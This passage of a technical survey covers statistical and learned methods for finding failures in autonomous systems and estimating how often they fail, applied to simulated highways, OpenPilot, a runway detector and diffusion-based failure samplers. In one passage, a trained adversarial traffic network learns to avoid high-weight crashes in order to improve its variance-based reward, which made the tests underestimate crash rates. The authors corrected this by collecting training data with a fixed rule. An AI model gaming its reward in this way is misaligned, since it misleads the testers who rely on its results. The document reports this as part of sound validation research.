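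In 1,000 samples on a multi-lane road, the network caused 155 crashes on average and the cross-entropy method caused 118. In a single lane, the network caused 104 and the cross-entropy method caused 528. The network's simulations also took longer, at 7.2 seconds each on the multi-lane road compared with 2.2 for the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method therefore found more than twice as many crashes per second on the multi-lane road.

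Chang and colleagues also measured coverage, using features of each crash such as its timing and the cars involved. The network's crashes had slightly better coverage in the single lane, but on the multi-lane road the network scored better on one measure and the cross-entropy method on the other. They conclude that the network's crashes are more realistic, because it drove more like a normal car. The averages support this, but the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated trials.

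*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic traffic. Its program picks a few vehicles that are likely to interact with the car under test and steers them towards a collision while the model generates the scene. A penalty limits the steering. For this kind of model, the penalty equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the steered traffic departs from ordinary traffic, so the tester can trade realism against danger explicitly. But the program also blends a rough sketch of the intended collision into the scene partway through, and the penalty as defined doesn't count that change.

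Guo and colleagues report that their method produced 9% more collisions than the best earlier method on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, and up to 21% more on nuPlan, another such dataset. Retraining the driving policy on the scenes where it had failed made it substantially more robust. A policy retrained this way has learned to handle attacks from one generator, so a fair test of it needs failures from a different source.

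## Highway driving: estimating how often a system fails

The searches at the pedestrian crossing found collisions, but a regulator or an insurer couldn't learn from them how often such collisions would happen in traffic. That requires estimating the failure probability. Researchers have worked hardest on this for highway driving, where accidents are rare and other drivers cause most of the uncertainty.

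### How many plain runs it takes

Monte Carlo simulation draws N runs from the disturbance model and reports the fraction that fail. If the true failure probability is p, the standard error of that fraction, relative to p, is

√( (1 − p) / (pN) )

In the toy example, where a run fails if its four pushes add up to 8 or more, p is about 3.2 in 100,000. Estimating p with a standard error of 10% takes about 3.2 million runs. About 100 of them fail, and for rare failures the precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs.

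Showing that failures are rarer than some limit takes fewer runs. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a failure rate p of 1 in 1,000, this drops below 5% at about 3,000 runs, so 3,000 runs without a failure rule out that rate with 95% confidence. In general, N runs without a failure rule out rates above about 3/N. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

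Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound, requires far more runs. For any N independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its true mean by p₀ or more is at most 2 exp(−2Np₀²). With p₀ = 0.001, this falls to 5% only at about 1.8 million runs. The number is so high because the bound must hold even for a fair coin, whose results vary much more than those of a test that almost never fails. The gap widens as p₀ shrinks. At one in a million, Hoeffding's inequality needs 1.8 trillion runs, compared with 3 million for the other method.

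Neither bound holds for runs chosen by a failure search, because both assume independent runs drawn from the disturbance model. A search picks each run based on earlier ones, so 3,000 clean runs may all come from one small neighbourhood. In the toy example, a search that kept trying negative pushes could run forever without finding a failure. A tester who wants a bound after a search needs fresh, independent runs. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026), for example, counts violations only on independent runs that were not used to fit its solution.

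### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, under which failures are common. It then corrects for having done so. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q inside the definition of the failure probability:

P_fail = ∫ 1{X fails} p(X) dX = ∫ 1{X fails} [ p(X) / q(X) ] q(X) dX

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from q, in which each failing run counts as p(X)/q(X) of a failure. This ratio is the run's weight. If a failing run is 50 times as likely under the proposal as in real operation, it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, provided q can produce every failing run that p can.

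The ideal proposal draws only failing runs, in their natural proportions:

q*(X) = p(X) / P_fail if X fails, and 0 otherwise

Every weight then equals P_fail, so a single run gives the exact answer. Testers can't use this proposal directly, because its formula contains P_fail, but it serves as a target for the other methods to approximate.

A simple choice in the toy problem is to shift the mean of each push from 0 to 2. The final position S then has a mean of 8, so half the runs fail. The weight is exp(8 − 2S), so a run that ends at exactly 8 counts as 0.00034 of a failure and one that ends at 10 counts as 0.000006. Reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 450 runs instead of 3.2 million.

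Suppose that ending at −8 or below is also a failure, which doubles the true probability to 6.3 in 100,000. Under the same shifted proposal, a run reaches −8 about six times in 10¹⁶. The tester's 450 runs will all miss that side and give an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000, half the true rate. The estimated standard error will still be about 10%, and the tester will have no sign of the error in the data. The estimator is still unbiased, because a run that did reach −8 would have a weight of at least 26 billion.

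Drawing half the runs with a mean of 2 and half with a mean of −2 fixes the problem, and about 450 runs are again enough, but the tester must already know about the second kind of failure.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns a proposal from the simulator's scores. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with adjustable means, and a score that gets lower as a run gets more dangerous. The method then repeats these steps:

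1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, starting with the disturbance model itself.
2. Find the score that cuts off the most dangerous few per cent of the batch. Use this as a temporary failure threshold, unless it is already beyond the real one, in which case use the real one.
3. Weight each run beyond the threshold by p/q.
4. Fit the family to these weighted runs by maximum likelihood, and use the result as the next proposal.

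At the end, the tester draws a new batch from the final proposal and computes the importance sampling estimate.

Suppose the method keeps the most dangerous 10% of a very large batch in the toy example and adjusts only the mean push. In the first round, the threshold is a final position of 2.6 and the mean push moves to 0.88. In the second, the threshold is 6.1 and the mean moves to 1.66. In the third, the threshold reaches 8 and the mean becomes 2.11, close to the shift of 2 chosen by hand. The temporary thresholds let the method learn before it has sampled any real failures.

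Its weakness is that if an early batch happens to favour one kind of failure, later batches contain even less of the others, because each batch is drawn from the proposal the previous one produced. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports that the updates can become unstable when the proposal concentrates on a small part of the failure region. The paper's method instead starts from a mixture of normal distributions spread out for coverage, and limits their covariances to keep the variance of the estimate finite.

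### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids choosing a family. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P(score below γ) = P(below L₁) × P(below L₂, given below L₁) × … × P(below γ, given below the last level)

Here γ is the failure threshold and L₁, L₂, … are levels that approach it. In the toy example, one run in ten ends above 2.6, one in ten of those above 4.7, one in ten of those above 6.2, and one in ten of those above 7.4. Of the runs above 7.4, about 32% end above the failure threshold of 8. Each of these fractions is easy to estimate, and multiplying them, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32, gives a failure probability of about 3.2 in 100,000.

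The adaptive version chooses its levels as it goes:

1. Draw a population of runs from the disturbance model and score them.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of the population, the safest runs, lies above it. Record the fraction below.
3. Discard the safest runs and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random changes, using a rule that keeps runs in their natural proportions and rejects any change that lifts the score back above the level.
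5. Repeat until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiply the recorded fractions.

In theory, the relative variance of the splitting estimate grows with log(1/p), rather than with 1/p as in Monte Carlo. If the failure probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, Monte Carlo needs a thousand times as many runs to keep the same relative variance. Splitting needs about four times as many, because it needs twice the population and passes through twice as many levels. This assumes that the random changes mix the population well. If no run in the original population leads towards some kind of failure, small changes to the survivors may never reach it.

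*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to faults that develop over time, so the method doesn't rely on a whole run reaching failure by chance.

### Simulated traffic on Interstate 80

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system. They modelled a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with the car under test and five others.

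To get a disturbance model, they trained several neural networks to imitate human drivers in a public set of traffic videos, then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer. Each simulated run draws new weights, and so a new driving style, along with new starting positions, headings and speeds.

The score is the shortest time to collision during the run, where time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to meet if both kept their speed and heading. O'Kelly and colleagues measured it from the centre of the tested car, so it stays above zero even in a crash. They count a run as dangerous if its score falls below a threshold, which they vary to study rarer and more common events. Counting dangerous runs is roughly, but not exactly, the same as counting crashes, since two of their example runs score 0.23 seconds and only one is a crash.

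Importance weights can easily vary too much when there are hundreds of disturbances. If a standard normal disturbance has no effect on failure, shifting its mean by half a standard deviation multiplies the average squared importance weight by 1.28. Four such shifts multiply it by 2.7, and 404 multiply it by about 7 × 10⁴³. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore let the mean of each network weight move by at most 0.01, which also keeps the simulated drivers reasonably human.

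One of the tested cars relies on lidar (laser ranging), and the other steers by camera. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors. Each method used 100,000 runs for the lidar car and 50,000 for the camera car, not counting the runs used to train the proposal.

| Car | Threshold | Cross-entropy | Monte Carlo | Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
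| Lidar | 0.14 s | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Lidar | 0.15 s | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 8.1 ± 0.8 |
| Lidar | 0.19 s | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 | 133 ± 3 |
| Lidar | 0.20 s | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 | 186 ± 4 |
| Camera | 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | not run |
| Camera | 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | not run |
| Camera | 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | not run |
| Camera | 0.25 s | 45 ± 14 | 68 ± 11 | not run |

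O'Kelly and colleagues report that their cross-entropy method produces 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as Monte Carlo. The gain in precision is smaller when the runs used for training are counted. For the lidar car, learning the proposal distribution took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If Monte Carlo had used all 600,000 runs, its standard error at the 0.14-second threshold would have been about half that of the cross-entropy method. The camera car's simulations were about 15 times slower, so training used only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. For that car, the cross-entropy method is more precise than Monte Carlo at three of the four thresholds even with training included.

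For the camera car, the cross-entropy estimate is below the Monte Carlo estimate at every threshold, which is a little worrying. At 0.24 seconds it is less than half as large, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Chance may explain this pattern, since the four estimates share the same runs. But a proposal that misses some kinds of failure would produce the same pattern, and there is no larger Monte Carlo test of this car to show which explanation is right.

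The learned proposal places the other cars so that they box in the car under test, and makes the cars behind it 20% faster. Many of the dangerous runs are sideswipes, partly because of how O'Kelly and colleagues defined the score. A car's side is closer to its centre than its bumper is, so side impacts get lower scores.

### OpenPilot in sun and rain

The following year, three researchers at the company Trustworthy AI tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that Comma AI sells for ordinary cars. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, call this the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system. (Warner and colleagues, whose truck tests came seven years later, write that learned importance sampling had only been tried on simpler academic planners, which overlooks it.)

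The researchers connected OpenPilot to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. OpenPilot's source code is mostly public, but the software was designed for Comma AI's own camera hardware and a real-time clock. Its modules also exchanged messages in an unpredictable order, so the same inputs could give different runs. To make runs repeatable, the researchers had to make the message order constant and run the software on the simulator's clock.

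The scene again has six vehicles, on a 1-kilometre stretch of highway, and each run lasts at most ten seconds. The disturbances are 426 numbers that set the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the weights of the other drivers' networks. A failure is a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, here measured between the outlines of the vehicles.

Norden and colleagues estimated that about one run in 10,000 fails. A ten-second run at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure every 1,250 miles. They checked the estimate against 160,000 Monte Carlo runs. At that rate, those runs would contain only about 16 failures, so the check is uncertain by about 25%.

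The highway study used multilevel splitting with a starting population of 450 runs. For failures, this reduced the variance of the estimate by up to ten times compared with the same number of Monte Carlo runs. Monte Carlo was better for events more common than about one in 1,000, because splitting uses runs to approach an event that random sampling already reaches.

Splitting produces a set of failures but no easy way to generate more. Norden and colleagues therefore trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes simple random noise into a chosen distribution, to imitate these failures, and used it as an importance sampling proposal. The variance fell to about a hundredth of Monte Carlo's. They gave Monte Carlo extra runs to match the computation used for splitting, which makes the comparison much fairer than one that leaves out training. But a flow trained on failures from one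 splitting run will also miss the kinds of failure that run missed, and as in the toy example, low variance doesn't show that nothing was missed.

The failures fell into four groups, which differ in weather (direct sun or rain) and in how fast the vehicles approached each other. The most instructive failures involve sun. In one run, sun blinded the vision system, which correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software didn't respond cautiously to this, and OpenPilot accelerated into the car. Testing either module alone would have missed this failure because neither had failed badly.

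The figure of 1,250 miles comes from a simulation without radar, which CARLA could not simulate, or a human driver responsible for intervening. Most cars that used OpenPilot had both, so the figure is not its crash rate on real roads.

### Changing traffic only where it matters

The other cars make thousands of small decisions in a run, and a proposal that alters all of them will produce weights that vary widely. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that a few hostile changes to otherwise natural traffic are enough to estimate how often a system fails. At any step where a car follows its natural behaviour, p and q are equal, so the step doesn't affect the weight.

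The remaining problem is to learn when to make those changes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to do this. At each moment, a formula picks the car best placed to cause a crash and the manoeuvre it could use. The network then sets the probability that the car makes this manoeuvre.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at such tasks because almost all of its data came from moments when no crash was possible. Dense reinforcement learning deletes those moments and joins the rest together. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of time steps. Feng and colleagues prove that the deletion doesn't bias the learning signal as long as the other cars' possible actions at the deleted moments couldn't change the outcome. In practice they approximate this condition by estimating the crash risk over the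 next second.

The network's reward is based directly on the variance of the estimate. A crash with a large weight adds a lot of variance, so the network can improve its reward by never causing that crash. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on runs it had generated itself, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that makes the hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time, whatever the network has learned.

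On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about 1.6 times in ten million natural runs of 400 metres. Estimating this rate to within 30% (at 90% confidence) would take 190 million natural runs, but only about 91,000 runs with the trained traffic, or about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common, but that figure overstates the reduction in runs about tenfold because the crashes have unequal weights in the estimate.

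The comparison leaves out the computation used for training, which ran on 500 processor cores. However, the same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving system, about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic, so a tester can use one training run to evaluate many systems.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real Lincoln MKZ among virtual cars on two test tracks in Michigan. They needed 156 and 117 laps to reach the same precision, about 100,000 times fewer than with natural traffic. Two simplifications make these figures less impressive. The full traffic model would have taken around 10,000 laps, so they replaced it with simpler driver models. The car also received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the tests largely bypassed its perception.

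### Proposals that depend on the state

If the simulator reveals its state, the proposal can depend on the current state instead of being one fixed distribution over whole runs. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network that maps the current state to a normal distribution over the next disturbance. The weight of a run is the product of p/q over its steps.

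This helps in the two-sided toy example. A rule such as "push further in whichever direction the position has already moved" reaches both 8 and −8, which a single fixed shift cannot do.

Training keeps a set of runs in memory. In each round, the network generates a candidate to replace each stored run. If the candidate's weight is higher, it always replaces the stored run. Otherwise, it does so with a probability equal to its weight divided by the stored run's weight. This step uses a smooth curve instead of a sharp line between failing and safe runs, so near failures also count. The network then learns to imitate the stored runs, which gradually come to resemble natural failures.

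Delecki and colleagues tested the method on a balancing pendulum, a car at a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and an F-16 ground-collision avoidance system. All four fail between 2 and 7 times in 100,000 runs. The table shows the average size of the error, as a share of the true failure probability, over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| Method | Pendulum | Crossing | Aircraft | F-16 |
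|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent proposal | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

Each "true" value is estimated from ten million Monte Carlo runs and is uncertain by 4% to 7%, so the smallest errors in the table are about as small as this test could detect.

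On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method makes the same mistake as on the toy problem. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the learned proposal only ever pushed it one way. The method's estimates were about half the true rate in every trial, with a spread of only 5 percentage points. Monte Carlo had a larger average error, but its estimates scattered so widely that no tester would trust them. The cross-entropy error is more dangerous because the estimates agree closely enough to look reliable.

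### Guarantees from a finite number of weighted runs

An ordinary standard error can't account for a large weight that the tester hasn't yet drawn. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) points out that even a well-chosen proposal can produce extreme weights in its tails. It proves error bounds that hold for a finite number of runs and grow only mildly with the number of disturbances. But the bounds depend on the distance to the failure region and the shape of its boundary, which a black-box tester would first have to find out.

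Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prevent extreme weights instead. They draw a share α of the runs from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the disturbance model. Even a run that the targeted proposal would never produce then has a weight of at most W = 1/(1 − α). With α at one half, no run can count as more than two failures. Because the weights have a limit, the true failure probability is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

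Z + √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 W ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1) )

Z is the importance sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. (One version of the formula in the paper extends the square root over the last term, but the proof shows that it covers only the middle term.) A good proposal makes V small, so the upper limit quickly approaches the true value.

In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to stay within a range of heights, and about 1.37% of its starting conditions led to a violation. With a million runs, the new limit on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary Monte Carlo. The new limit also approached the true rate faster than Monte Carlo's did in a test of adaptive cruise control, where about 0.85% of starting conditions led to a collision.

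These failures occur around once in 100 runs, and the formula suggests that the method will help less with much rarer ones. At 95% confidence, the formula's last term alone is at least 8.6/N, however good the proposal is. Certifying a rate below one in a million would therefore take more than 8.6 million runs, whereas 3 million Monte Carlo runs without a failure would be enough. Importance sampling can estimate the rate of very rare failures with few runs, but guaranteeing the estimate this way still takes many.

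The limit also assumes that the tester fixes N in advance. If the tester instead checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good, the actual confidence level is lower than the formula gives. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) therefore requires bounds that hold at every stopping time, and notes that the usual results of rare-event methods do not.

### When the disturbance model is wrong

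All these methods estimate the failure rate under the disturbance model p(X). If p is wrong, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error that p introduces. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they match, on average, the result of testing in the simulated natural traffic.

The probability of a rare failure is very sensitive to small errors in p, as we saw when the toy's pushes had a slightly larger spread. Errors in the correlations between disturbances can matter even more. Suppose each of the toy's pushes still follows the standard normal distribution, but every pair of pushes has a correlation of 0.2. The failure probability rises about 25-fold, to 78 in 100,000, and a tester who checked each push separately against recorded data would not detect the error.

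The highway studies make assumptions of this kind. In the OpenPilot tests, all five other cars in a run use the same network weights, so the drivers are all aggressive or all calm. Real drivers on the same road vary more, and it isn't obvious whether the assumption makes crashes more or less common. O'Kelly and colleagues fitted their distribution of 404 weights to fewer than 404 trained networks, so the unusual driving styles that cause crashes come mostly from assuming that the weights are normally distributed, rather than from data.

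O'Kelly and colleagues correctly argue that their method still finds dangerous situations efficiently when p is inaccurate. Those failures are worth fixing, but their estimated frequency, and any ranking based on it, may be far off.

With importance sampling, a tester can check how much the assumptions matter by reweighting old runs instead of simulating new ones. According to the weather distribution that Norden and colleagues published, it rains in about 42% of their simulated runs. To estimate the failure rate in a place where it rains 5% of the time, a tester can multiply the weight of every rainy run by 0.12 and of every dry run by 1.6. This works only for conditions that the runs already include. The simulation has no snow, so reweighting cannot show how OpenPilot would perform in it.

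## A runway detector: mapping the whole region of failure

A search can find one kind of failure and miss another. Methods that look for the most likely failure do this by design. Importance sampling can also do it unintentionally, as in the two-sided toy example, where the omission halved the estimated failure rate. An engineer who repairs the failure the search found may therefore leave behind a second one that is only slightly less likely.

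One traditional shortcut for this problem in structural engineering is to find the single most likely failure, draw a flat or gently curved boundary through it and calculate the probability of landing on the far side. This gives the exact answer for the original toy example, in which a run fails if four pushes add up to 8 or more, because the real boundary is flat. But *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection* (2015) warns that such methods may fail when there are several failure regions.

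As in the toy example, the data may not reveal the error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) points out that the data look just as they would if the failure region were smaller.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) addresses this danger by training a classifier to enclose every failure, even if it also encloses some safe runs. The probability of the enclosed region is then an upper limit on the failure probability. The guarantee assumes that increasing a disturbance never turns a failure into a safe run. The original toy example satisfies this assumption, but the two-sided version doesn't, because a larger push can make a run safe when it would otherwise have ended at −8.

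If there are only a few disturbances, a tester can instead try to map all the inputs that cause failures.

### One image at a time

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) mapped the whole region of failure for a prototype runway detector. The detector is a neural network that marks the corners of the runway in images from an autonomous aircraft's forward camera, so that the aircraft can work out its position while landing. A failure is an image in which the network misses the runway.

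The flight simulator X-Plane generates each image from the angle of the approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). In the disturbance model, the angle follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and short distances are more likely than long ones.

Each test is a single image, so the tester doesn't have to search an enormous number of possible sequences, which was the main difficulty in the earlier cases. But the tester learns only whether the detector passed or failed. The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting don't work well here because they need a score that shows how close a run came to failure.

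### Fitting a map to passes and failures

Bayesian safety validation fits a Gaussian process, the statistical model used in Bayesian optimisation, to the results so far. A Gaussian process predicts quantities that can take any value, whereas a test result is 0 or 1. Moss and colleagues therefore treat a pass as a failure probability just above 0 and a failure as one just below 1, and convert both to log-odds. The Gaussian process predicts the log-odds z(x) for an untested input x, and the logistic function turns this back into a probability (leaving out a scaling constant):

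f̂(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(x)))

The model also gives an uncertainty σ(x). Far from any test, z returns to 0 and the predicted probability of failure returns to one half.

In each round, three rules each choose one new image:

1. **Explore.** Choose the input with the highest value of σ(x) p(x)^(1/αt).
2. **Refine the boundary.** Choose the input with the highest value of [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] p(x)^(1/αt).
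3. **Sample the failure region.** Draw an input at random from the disturbance model, but only from the region where f̂(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least one half.

Here p(x) is the likelihood of the input, t is the round number and α is a constant. The product f̂(1 − f̂) is highest where the model predicts that a pass and a failure are equally likely, so the second rule chooses test inputs along the predicted edge of the failure region.

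The exponent makes the first two rules start with likely inputs and spread out later. Suppose α is 1 and one input is a hundredth as likely as another. In the first round, its lower likelihood multiplies its score by 0.01 relative to the other's. By the tenth round the factor is 0.63, and by the hundredth it is 0.95, so likelihood hardly matters.

After the last round, the method lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the inputs. It counts a point as a failure if f̂ is at least one half and estimates the failure probability as

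P_fail ≈ (sum of p(x) over the predicted failures) / (sum of p(x) over all grid points)

This step uses the fitted model instead of the detector, so 250,000 predictions need no new images.

### The result and the baselines

Moss and colleagues ran 333 rounds, or 999 images. The detector failed on 571 of them, in several separate regions. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, and the estimate stabilized after just over 400 images.

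Monte Carlo simulation would find only about six failures in 999 images, giving a relative standard error of about 41%. Reducing that to 10% would take about 17,000 images. That seems feasible when each test is a single image, and it would have been a valuable check. But Moss and colleagues ran their Monte Carlo comparison only on simple mathematical problems with known answers, so the detector's true failure rate remains unknown.

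On the three simple problems, the new method reached a stable estimate in fewer than 1,000 tests, and in about 100 on two of them. Monte Carlo and adaptive importance sampling did worse with 252,500 tests each, and Monte Carlo found no failures on one problem.

Moss and colleagues also kept the Gaussian process but replaced the three rules with simpler ways of choosing tests, such as an even grid or uniform random sampling. On the problem designed to resemble the runway detector, the simpler methods produced maps that were right for about 99% of the input range, but their probability estimates were off by 26% to 58%. The three rules produced a map that was 99.98% right and an estimate within 0.7%. Even a small error in the map can make the estimate bad if it covers the likely failures.

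They then removed rules one at a time on a problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 tests per trial.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Refine the boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Sample the failure region only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

A search that refines the boundary without exploring concentrates on one region and misses the other. Exploring alone finds few failures, but its estimate is almost as good as the one from all three rules together.

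Moss and colleagues report that the method was supplementing the FAA's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They stress that the estimate depends heavily on the disturbance model, and suggest learning that model from recorded flights. Missing the runway in one image does not amount to an accident, since the camera takes many images during an approach.

### Where the map can be wrong

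Suppose the detector also fails in a pocket a tenth of a degree wide and a tenth of a nautical mile long, centred on an approach angle of 3 degrees and a distance of half a mile. Under the disturbance model, about 5.6 in 1,000 images fall in this pocket, nearly as many as in the entire failure region the method mapped. An evenly spaced grid of 999 images would have only a 43% chance of landing one inside it. The three rules favour likely inputs, so they would probably do better, but they could still miss it.

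If the tests missed a pocket of failures, the final estimate would not show it. The estimate counts a grid point with a predicted failure probability of 0.49 as a pass, just like one at 0.01. It settled after 400 images, but it would also have settled if every test had missed the same pocket.

Plain random tests are a good safeguard. In this example, 999 images drawn from the disturbance model would have a 99.6% chance of hitting the pocket at least once. If the map correctly predicted the results of 5,000 fresh random images, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the map was wrong for at most 6 in 10,000 images, about a tenth of the estimated failure rate. For a system that fails once in a million runs, achieving the same precision relative to the failure rate would take about 30 million tests.

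Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, use some of the tests to correct the map. They point out that a surrogate's errors carry over into any estimate made from it, and eventually stop shrinking even if every new test targets the boundary. When their method detects this, it draws a large random sample from the disturbance model and uses the remaining tests on the points whose classification is least certain, replacing the surrogate's predictions there with real results. This corrects mistakes near a known boundary, but the surrogate may still misclassify a pocket that has never been tested while assigning it low uncertainty.

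A map can also become unreliable when the requirement changes. *Active learning for structural reliability analysis with multiple limit state functions* (2023) studied structures with one threshold for damage and another for failure. Surrogates trained for one threshold gave unstable estimates for the other. Alternating between the two thresholds during training worked for both, with the same number of tests.

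The number of inputs is a harder limit. With six inputs instead of two, a grid of 500 points per input would have about 16 million billion points. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day and weather, which would require replacing the grid with some form of sampling. Fitting a Gaussian process also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tests. A disturbance sequence with hundreds of values has far too many inputs to map this way.

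### Learning to generate failing sequences

For long sequences, a tester can train a model to generate examples from the failure region instead of mapping the region itself. The truck tests described at the start used one such method, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), introduced in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024). DiFS is designed to generate failing disturbance trajectories in the same proportions as they would occur in real operation.

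Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to real examples in many small steps and fitting a neural network to undo each step. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new example. In DiFS, the examples are disturbance trajectories, and the network also takes a target robustness as input, so the tester can request a trajectory that brings the system within a given distance of failure.

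At first there are no failures to learn from, so training approaches them gradually:

1. Draw trajectories from the disturbance model, simulate them and record their robustness. Train the network on them, and set a threshold that the most dangerous 30% or 50% meet.
2. Ask the network for new trajectories, with targets spread evenly between the current threshold and failure.
3. Simulate these trajectories and record the robustness they actually reach, which may differ from the target.
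4. Lower the threshold to match the most dangerous 30% or 50% of the new batch.
5. Retrain the network on every trajectory so far that meets the threshold, then return to step 2. Stop when the threshold reaches failure.

Unlike the cross-entropy method, DiFS keeps its earlier batches, which helps it retain kinds of failure that are scarce in the latest one. But it doesn't weight trajectories by their likelihood under the disturbance model, and that model directly shapes only the first batch. Nothing in the loop ensures that the generated failures keep their natural proportions, so those proportions have to be tested.

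### Measuring fidelity and variety

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on a two-dimensional toy problem and four simulated systems: a balancing pendulum, a car at an intersection, a lunar lander and an F-16 with automatic ground-collision avoidance. The lander has 400 disturbances per run and the F-16 has 1,200. They collected 1,000 true failures for each system by Monte Carlo simulation. The lander fails only about once in 1.8 million runs, so collecting its failures took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

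They compared these true failures with 1,000 runs generated by each method. Around each true failure, they drew a neighbourhood just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest true failure. Coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated run. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated run lies in, divided by five, so it is high when the generated runs resemble common failures. If a pendulum falls to the left in half the true failures and a method generates only falls to the right, the method's density can be high but its coverage can't be much above 50%.

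| System | Method | Runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 88% |
| Lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | none | none |
| Lander | AST | 91% | 0.11 | 3% |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 98% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 34% |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.16 | 0.2% |

AST's low coverage fits its tendency, already seen in the aircraft and driving tests, to return variations of a single failure.

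DiFS caused failures far more often here than in the truck tests, where only about 3% of its runs ended in a collision. Part of the reason may be that DiFS had 1,000 training runs for the truck, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 for each system here.

A tester can calculate density and coverage only with an existing large set of true failures. These metrics show that DiFS works on systems where Monte Carlo is possible, but a tester who needs DiFS because Monte Carlo is too slow can't measure how many kinds of failure DiFS has missed.

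### Common failures can crowd out rare ones

DiFS starts every run from the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends it to varying starting positions at a four-way intersection. The car under test comes from the south, and a second vehicle may come from any direction. About 757 runs in a million end in a collision when the second vehicle comes from the north, compared with 1.45 in a million when it comes from the south.

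In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) report that they first tried to train one model for all four directions. Collisions from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model missed those from other directions, so they trained a separate model for each direction.

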